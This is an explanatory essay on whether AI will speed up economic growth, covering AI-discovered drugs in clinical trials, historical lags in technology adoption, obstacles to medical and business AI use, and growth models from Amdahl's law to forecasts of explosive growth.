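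The results in patients are less impressive. Jayatunga and colleagues followed 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with phase 1 results had succeeded, or nearly 90%, well above the normal rate. In phase 2, only four of ten succeeded, which is about normal.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is safe, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and colleagues doubt even the phase 1 result. They point out that most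 of these projects used familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

Ten drugs are also too few to show whether AI has changed the phase 2 success rate. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have made success much more or much less likely.

Some prominent candidates have since failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports limited efficacy for a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, and says BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug disappointed. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because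 the company that discovered it relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label and is now in phase 3. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The trial is expected to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, give them the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and measure how quickly their lung function declines, according to Respiratory Therapy.

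The earlier evidence for the drug is encouraging but thin. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 ml more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The margins of error are wide, from 11 to 186 ml for the drug and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. A rough calculation from these figures puts the benefit at about 119 ml, give or take 130, so the drug may have had no effect. A larger and longer trial can resolve this uncertainty.

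### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

Suppose discovery and preclinical work take four and a half years, and trials and review take another seven, for a total of eleven and a half. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls by 35%, to about seven and a half years. Even if the first part took no time at all, that would save only another five months.

Rentosertib is following roughly this path. Its discovery took a year and a half, and it entered phase 1 in 2021. Insilico Medicine reports that the lead investigator of the drug's phase 3 trial expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Trials and review would then have taken eight or nine years.

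A shorter wait for each drug doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. If hospitals can run only a fixed number of trials, faster discovery will lengthen the queue of candidates. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the costly or failure-prone part of making a medicine. Firms also tend to pursue the same targets. According to Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), about a quarter of the drug projects in the 2024 pipeline aimed at 37 targets, with more than 50 drugs for each. Trials of these drugs compete for similar patients, so if molecules become cheaper to find and more of them reach trials, recruitment could get harder.

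The number of trials can grow, since promising drugs attract money and hospitals can hire staff. But adding phase 2 and 3 trials takes patients and trained staff as well as money, and the number of these trials will probably grow more slowly than the number of drug candidates.

The best reply to the queue argument is that AI could choose better drugs rather than just more of them. Of 100 drugs entering trials, 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and ten succeed. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, about 46 would reach phase 3 and 20 would succeed, without any trial becoming faster. Or firms could get the same ten successes from 50 drugs and run half as many early trials, which would shorten the queue. A 2026 model by Bender, Scannell and colleagues, described in Timmerman Report, supports this. They compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each step, and found that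 better odds in clinical trials, especially around phase 2, helped most.

So a moderate improvement in success rates would matter more than a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery. But it is much less certain that AI can raise success rates. AI improves quickly when it gets fast, cheap and accurate feedback, as it does from computer code. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that drug research lacks such feedback because the real test is whether patients get better, and that can take years to find out. She also thinks scientists don't yet understand human disease well enough for AI to find cures by reasoning from existing data. If so, AI may mostly help firms design good molecules for the wrong targets.

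But AI doesn't need a full understanding of a disease to improve the odds. Drugs succeed more often when strong evidence shows that their target causes the disease, so AI could help by finding more such evidence in genetic and patient data. Better measurements could also show earlier whether a drug is working, or which patients are likely to respond. But as with any surrogate endpoint, researchers have to observe both the early sign and the eventual outcome in many patients to prove that one predicts the other, and a firm that pays for this work also helps its competitors. David Shaywitz, who wrote the Timmerman Report article, suggests that public funders and disease foundations should pay for it, as the US government did for the Framingham study.

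The trial results so far can't settle whether AI will improve the odds, because the ten phase 2 results come from drugs that companies designed in 2023 or earlier, with far weaker systems than those of 2026. A drug that a company starts designing with today's models is unlikely to have phase 2 results before about 2030, even if the design takes only a few months.

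## Why are inventions slow to come into use, and is AI an exception?

Unlike new drugs, most inventions can be sold without a regulator's approval, yet they have often taken decades to spread. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 major technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

This adoption lag is the time a technology takes to arrive in a country, excluding the further years before most people use it. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn reported that differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. This suggests that national laws and customs are not the main cause of delay. But some institutional obstacles affect the same technology in many countries, so they would count as differences between technologies.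 For example, many governments gave a single company a monopoly over telephones.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Counted from | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
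| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies usually have shorter lags, but these figures exaggerate the change. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch but solar power from the first silicon cell, which was far too expensive for general use. Their 4G data also end in 2023, so 4G, which launched in 2009, can't show a lag of more than 14 years, however long the last countries take to get it. The trend is still real, because Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shrinking for two centuries, starting long before digital technology.

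### Why factories were slow to gain from electric motors

The economic historian Paul David's 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer" gave the best-known explanation of a long lag between invention and widespread use. The first power stations opened in London and New York around 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

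In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network describes how owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it. At first many factories replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use a lighter single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

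To get these gains, a firm needed a new building and workers who knew the new system. An owner whose steam-powered factory still ran well had good reason to wait until it wore out. Electricity also had to become cheaper. Electric motors didn't supply half of factory power until around 1920, about forty years after the first power stations. Old buildings and the time it took to work out a better layout caused most of the delay, and regulators caused little of it.

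### Costs first, gains later

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm buys an AI system, and five of the workers spend a year redesigning procedures and training their colleagues. Output falls to $9.5 million, so productivity seems to fall by 5%, because statisticians don't count better procedures as output. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce $10.8 million. Productivity now seems to jump by almost 14%, although it is only 8% higher than before the firm bought the system, and some of that gain comes from the previous year's work.

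In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after its graph, which dips before it rises. They estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They infer this investment from the stock market, as they explain in the 2018 draft. If a firm's market value rises by more than it has spent on equipment, they attribute the difference to assets such as training and new procedures. But a high share price can also reflect monopoly power or excessive optimism, so 15.9% may be too high.

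Adopting AI can also cause real losses at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were initially less productive, by about 1.3% for each standard deviation of AI use. Their stocks of unfinished goods grew, a sign that production was running less smoothly. McElheran and colleagues also report a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had staff with the right skills.

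Older firms lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well, such as systematically tracking production. Early users later grew faster than other firms, with employment rising by 0.8% over four years while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. However, that comparison includes only firms that survived the dip, and the data predate ChatGPT.

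There is less evidence on newer AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports a J-curve in profits among large companies that had built AI deeply into their business, but little effect on productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives, who thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But their answers about revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of 0.6%. Their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%.

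This could mean that the benefits take about a year to reach revenue, or that managers overestimate what AI does for them. We can't use the J-curve to tell in advance which explanation is right, because a technology that never pays off also starts with costs and no gains.

### What stands between an AI diagnosis and a patient?

Some lags would remain even if every user were trained and eager. A hospital whose doctors want an AI system may still need a regulator to authorise it, an insurer to pay for it and a purchasing department to agree a contract. State laws generally allow only licensed professionals to diagnose patients, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes.

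AI can already do very well at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a study, described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI correctly diagnosed 83% and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, so its advantage wasn't limited to very hard cases.

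A hospital would still need to know how the system performs with real patients, who forget symptoms and describe them badly, and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five have something dangerous. A system that catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the others would send about 50 people for needless scans. Tests on difficult published cases can't measure the false alarm rate, because the patients in those cases were ill.

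Hundreds of hospitals have used, without such evidence, a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic included the program in the record-keeping software it supplies to many American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

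By contrast, the company IDx tested its software for diabetic eye disease in a trial with 900 patients before the FDA authorised it in 2018. The software can detect the disease from photographs without a specialist to interpret them. Clinics got a billing code for this kind of test in 2021. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims up to June 2023 for *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), and found only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims each, one for this eye disease and one for heart disease.

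Hospitals could switch on the sepsis program in software they already had, while clinics that wanted the eye test had to buy a camera, train staff and work out how to bill for it. In these two cases, adoption seems to have depended more on how easy the tool was to buy than on how good the evidence for it was.

Regulators can therefore reasonably demand a trial of diagnostic AI in ordinary clinics, followed by monitoring. A trial of accuracy needn't take as long as most drug trials, since the right diagnosis often becomes clear within weeks. Makers will improve their systems during the trial, so regulators need a way to approve updates without starting again. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices specify some future changes in advance.

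Some of the other obstacles are easier to justify than others. Patients need someone to hold responsible if a diagnosis is wrong, but a test's maker could accept that liability and insure against it. Insurers have reason to fear that a cheap test will lead to many more bills. A payment rule that covers a doctor's work but not an equally accurate and cheaper test is much harder to defend, because the delay it causes yields no information about safety.

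### Reactors and roads

Physical projects need permits too, but they also have construction problems of their own. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, even though experience should have made them cheaper. Over half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware.

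The cost of a nuclear reactor's containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explain only part of the increase. Productivity on recent construction sites was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

The direct cost of safety rules probably understates their full effect. If a regulator changes a requirement during construction, a crew may stand idle while engineers redo the drawings, and the accounts will show this as low productivity. But poor planning and unfinished designs also leave crews idle. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that lighter safety rules alone would make reactors cheap, though it can't show exactly how much they would save.

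In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2023) found a similar increase for roads. After inflation, the US spent more than three times as much on each new mile of interstate highway in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Labour and material prices explain little of the rise. Higher incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of it. The increase came as Americans gained more say in government decisions through new environmental laws and easier access to the courts. Residents could use these powers to demand a longer route or a noise barrier, for example.

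The evidence for this "citizen voice" explanation is mainly its timing, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between places with different rules. The two explanations also overlap. Richer residents may care more about noise, but they can impose their wishes on a highway agency only if the law gives them a way to do it. We therefore can't say how much of the rise came from incomes and how much from rules. Some of the extra money also bought quieter neighbourhoods, and spending per mile includes that cost but not the benefit to residents.

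### Waiting for the grid

New power plants can't sell electricity until they connect to the grid. According to the 2024 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* report, a typical American project that started operating in 2023 had applied to connect nearly five years earlier. For projects that started in 2008, the gap was less than two years. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were operating by the end of 2023.

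Part of the wait comes from how grid operators ran the queue. Most handled applications in the order they arrived and charged little to apply, so developers could propose plants at several sites and keep only the best. When a project dropped out, engineers might have to repeat their studies for the projects behind it. In 2023 federal regulators told operators to study projects in groups and demand larger deposits.

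The grid also lacks spare capacity, and a better queue can't add new lines. But Texas has connected plants faster under a rule that lets them start before the whole network has room for their power and cuts their output when the lines are full. The owners bear the risk of lost sales. This suggests that rules cause a substantial part of the delay elsewhere, though Texas also differs in other ways, and there is no estimate of how much of the national wait comes from rules and how much from physical shortages.

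Data centres need the same lines, substations and engineers as power stations. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that large new ones could wait up to seven years for a connection. A developer can avoid some of the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but these need an air-pollution permit, and the building usually needs local planning permission.

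Cato Institute's *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence* criticises environmental reviews because they can take six years. That figure is for slow cases, and many private data centres need no federal review unless they use federal land or money. The US Department of Energy is testing an AI tool that finds errors in grid applications, and this may remove some of the avoidable delay.

So far, these obstacles haven't prevented a construction boom. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the wider trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference worth 2.1% of GDP. The boom might have been larger with faster permits and connections. But developers who expect enough profit will pay to get round a delay, for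 instance by moving to another state, which builders of ordinary power lines or housing usually can't afford to do.

### A billion users and a quarter of businesses

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people were using its products each week, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Businesses have been slower. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) recounts that in September 2023 only 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. It jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. It has since reached 25%, according to Lichtenberg. About eight points of the rise since 2023 came from the new wording, and about seven came in the past year.

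Other surveys give much higher figures. TechInformed cites estimates that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. One reason for the gap is that the Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 30,000. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted firms by their number of employees, the share using AI in late 2025 and early 2026 was 32%, compared with 18% unweighted. Another reason is that some managers don't know their staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found workers using it at firms that had not adopted it.

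Most of this use is still shallow. In the same survey, 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit.

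Individuals can move faster because they don't need anyone's cooperation. A lawyer can try a chatbot in an evening and keep using it if it helps. Suppose it cuts the time to draft a contract from a day to an hour. If a partner still reviews contracts only on Fridays, clients get theirs no sooner. The firm earns more only if the lawyer fills the spare hours with other paid work, and it may earn less if it bills by the hour. To deliver contracts faster, the firm has to change how it reviews work and perhaps how it charges.

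Few firms have made such changes. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses in the state that use AI have not altered their operations to support it. The Independent Tribune notes that the state's results closely match the national ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the same reason why gains are large in experiments but modest in the wider economy. Experiments usually measure a single task, while firms have to reorganise the work around it.

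### Which obstacles do firms report?

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives at firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 for their reasons. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that the technology was too immature. Untrained staff and privacy concerns came next, at 36% each, and 33% were unsure what AI could do. Only 4% chose "restrictions". *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers about 2021 from American manufacturing plants. Cost and the lack of a suitable use were the most common, followed by a shortage of expertise.

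Regulation may matter more than these answers suggest. Concerns about privacy are partly about privacy law, and a clinic that has never considered letting AI diagnose patients won't list licensing as an obstacle. But finance is heavily regulated and has one of the highest rates of AI use. Regulation seems to block particular uses, such as unsupervised diagnosis, far more than it stops firms from using AI at all. For most businesses, learning to use AI and reorganising work around it are larger obstacles.

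AI could shorten these too. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. AI also improves without customers having to replace a building. Firms that called AI immature in 2025 were judging weaker systems than those now on sale. These are good reasons to expect shorter lags than for electricity, and AI has already spread to a quarter of American businesses in about four years, which is fast by historical standards.

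Managers still have to decide who answers for the AI's mistakes, and employees may resist changes that threaten their jobs. New firms avoid some of these problems because they can organise their work around AI from the start. This fits the manufacturing evidence, in which young firms lost less productivity than old ones when they adopted AI. How quickly the economy gains from AI may therefore depend on how easily new firms can take customers from established ones, which seems to have become harder in the US in recent decades.

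## How much can AI raise growth if some steps stay slow?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them at a computer and ten in a laboratory. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. If the computer work takes no time, the project still takes ten days, so it goes ten times as fast. If only 30 of the 100 days were computer work, the project would take at least 70 days however good the AI is, so it could go at most 1.43 times as fast.

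In general, if a share s of the work becomes x times faster, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / (s/x + 1 − s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As x grows, the gain approaches 1/(1 − s), and going beyond that limit requires shortening the slow part.

Economists reach the same formula from a production function, an equation that relates output to what goes into it. Write Y for output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on for the amount of each task, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tasks' weights, which add up to one. A common choice is

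Y = [a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + …]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even if the amount of every other task is infinite. Economists call such tasks weak links.

When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the equation becomes Y = 1/(a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …). Start with one unit of every task, so that output is one, then multiply by x the tasks whose weights add up to s. Output rises to 1/(s/x + 1 − s), which is Amdahl's law again. For any σ below one, making x unlimited and leaving the other tasks as they are raises output by a factor of

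[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the improved tasks' share of total costs before the change.

| Share of costs where AI becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If σ were one or more, every entry would be infinite. σ hardly matters while AI does 2% of the work, but when AI does 90%, the gain could be 80% or a thousandfold, depending on σ.

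### Why vastly better computers didn't speed up growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. In a simple model of automation by Joseph Zeira, economic growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines both rise as machines take over more tasks. The paper starts with the puzzle of why both were instead fairly steady in the US for most of the twentieth century.

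A σ below one can resolve the puzzle. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the tasks that are hard to improve take up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In one of Aghion, Jones and Jones's simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people do almost none. Workers still earn about two thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

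Computers seem to fit this pattern. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but no one is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The share of US business income that goes to computers has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. These figures largely predate the boom in AI hardware, however.

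Charles Jones's best-known example is software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. In his slides for a May 2026 talk, he explains that with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that software will do only what it does today. Software that can do a lawyer's or a chemist's work raises s itself, and people who expect rapid growth have that kind of software in mind.

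Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the final essay, reports a larger example from Charles Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. That matches the table's entry for a σ of 0.2, while a σ of 0.5 would double GDP. Both are one-off rises in the level of GDP. Spread over 20 years, the 19% rise would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

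### A forecast from past automation

These examples leave out the possibility that AI also speeds up research. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, include it in their model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They assume that either people or machines can do each task and that firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they gradually take over more tasks.

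A firm saves nothing when it first switches a task from a person to a machine, because the two cost the same at that point, but its savings grow as machines improve faster than people. If machines improve 3.6% a year faster, and wages and machine prices stay the same, then after 20 years the machine will do the task for about half the cost of a person.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much firms had automated by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines did in each decade. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combined with official data, these shares imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They also imply that the US would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (output not explained by the amount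 of labour and capital) if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The forecast adds a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines then take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate, which slows this loop. Jones and Tonetti set the strength of this effect, β, to 3, which is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

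They run the model at two speeds:

| | AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950 | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2% a year now, 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Later outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

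No economy can have an infinite income, so the last entry means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. That result also requires machines to take over every task eventually. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower scenario, this restriction makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

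The figures in the table come from the March 2026 version. In the January version, income in 2060 was 19% above trend, and the introduction described only the historical pattern. The May slides raise growth in the slower scenario by about a tenth of a percentage point. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, growth in the faster scenario now reaches 13% by 2040, and the newer value of σ is 0.2 instead of 0.3. So the slower forecast has changed little over the year, while the faster one has become considerably faster.

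Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends roughly on whether

[h + m/(1 − σ)] / g

is above one. Here h is how fast people improve (0.5% a year), m is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the current growth of total output (3%). With σ at 0.3, the dividing line is an m of about 1.75%. Jones and Tonetti measure 1.7% for US business and about 4% for computers. A small error in ChatGPT's answers could therefore change the very long-run outcome for US business from steady growth to an explosion, though the next few decades would look much the same.

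### What would unlimited intelligence do for research?

Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, applies the weak-link formula to a laboratory with a fixed budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He shows that the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and the elasticity σ. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated σ for hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about 0.5, the same as in Amdahl's law. That study compared teams with different members, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

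About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a gain of 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory could also move the money it had spent on them to the slow tasks and employ 1.5 times as many people, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI improved only half of the non-labour tasks in this way, because research still needs microscopes and buildings, the gain would drop to 1.44.

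The possible gains are much larger when AI takes over the researchers' own tasks. An infinitely capable AI could make research up to 225 times faster if it did 90% of what human researchers do now, but at most four times faster if it did 25%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of researchers' tasks, no matter how intelligent the AI is.

This explains why AI could transform one field and barely speed up another. Nearly every task in mathematics is reasoning, so the wave of solved problems in 2026 is what we would expect from the model. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, which still take time to run even if AI plans them. These multiples describe only the initial effect. If ideas get harder to find, some of the acceleration will fade.

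The part of this model most relevant to institutions is the rise in the gain from 1.5 to 2.25, which assumes that money can buy more of whatever is slow. A laboratory can hire another technician, but it usually can't pay an ethics committee to meet more often. The fees that drug firms pay the FDA for faster reviews are an exception. If the slow step has a fixed capacity, the gain stays at 1.5.

### The case for explosive growth

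The view that growth could explode comes from the same family of models. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth keeps accelerating if machines can do every task in production, and that income becomes infinite in finite time if machines can do every task in research. Jones and Tonetti list many others, including Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who find that explosive growth is possible once AI automates both production and research.

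According to this argument, a country can invest to get more machines but not more workers. With too few workers to run them, each extra machine adds less output than the last. If AI and robots can do everything that people do, the country can build workers too. Doubling the number of factories, computers and robots then doubles output even with existing technology. But twice as many machine researchers also improve the technology, so output more than doubles. That leaves more to invest, and the next doubling comes sooner.

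In the simplest version, research effort grows in proportion to the level of technology A, so that

dA/dt = c × A²,

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take ten, five and two and a half, and infinitely many would fit into 40 years. Energy, land or materials would stop this at some point, but four doublings would already make technology 16 times better in less than 38 years.

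Some models reach a similar result from more cautious assumptions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data that lets machines take over more tasks. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they produce runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Growth is less extreme in the economist Pascual Restrepo's model, where computers eventually do all the bottleneck work and the economy then grows as fast as computing power does.

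The loop could also run within AI research alone, without robots. AI systems would find ways to run more copies of themselves on the same chips, and the extra copies would do more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth. It finds that AI progress can't keep accelerating without these efficiency gains, and that it slows if each round of progress adds less research capacity than the next round requires.

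Computing power may limit this loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ between computing power and researchers from ten years of data on four leading AI firms. If progress depends on experiments with the largest models, σ is close to zero, and extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra chips. But the estimate depends heavily on how one models those experiments, and four firms are too few to settle the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labour and data could also hold the loop back.

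### Would the slow steps stay slow?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will stay weak for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines equally at every task. In reality, inventors have most reason to work on the step that holds up the rest, and that reason grows stronger as the other steps get faster. In the project with 90 days of computer work and ten in the laboratory, halving the laboratory time saves 5% of the total. Once AI has made the computer work instant, it saves 50%.

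Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop for AI that improves AI, and no digital workers whose number can grow independently of the human population. Adding these would probably speed up growth, though Coey concedes that they are much easier to suggest than to model.

Firms can also rearrange work to avoid a slow step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that firms give AI whole chains of steps. It can make sense to let AI do a step that a person would do better if AI also does the steps before and after it, because this avoids handing the work to a person and back. They find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. In their theory, a small improvement in AI can cause a large jump in productivity when it joins two short chains into a long one.

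Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, leaving weak links such as energy. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be rewiring old buildings and comforting patients with dementia for several decades.

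Bayesian Investor has a good point about the evidence, since the industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of what it does now. The prediction about robots is harder to accept, because it assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the main evidence for that comes from cognitive tasks. With a low σ, even perfect AI for the cognitive half of the economy gives only the modest gains in the table, so most of the case for explosive growth in the whole economy depends on the physical half.

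The other big uncertainty is the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because studies of how firms trade off labour and capital usually find values below one. But those studies covered ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, so their estimates may not apply to a world with a thousand times more digital workers. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes the same objection to a more optimistic forecast, which relied on how easily remote work had replaced other work around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. The replacement may have gone smoothly because firms moved the easiest tasks first.

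σ may also change as AI spreads. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of computer vision from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below it. If AI in general follows that path, its early successes will make the eventual gains look larger than they are.

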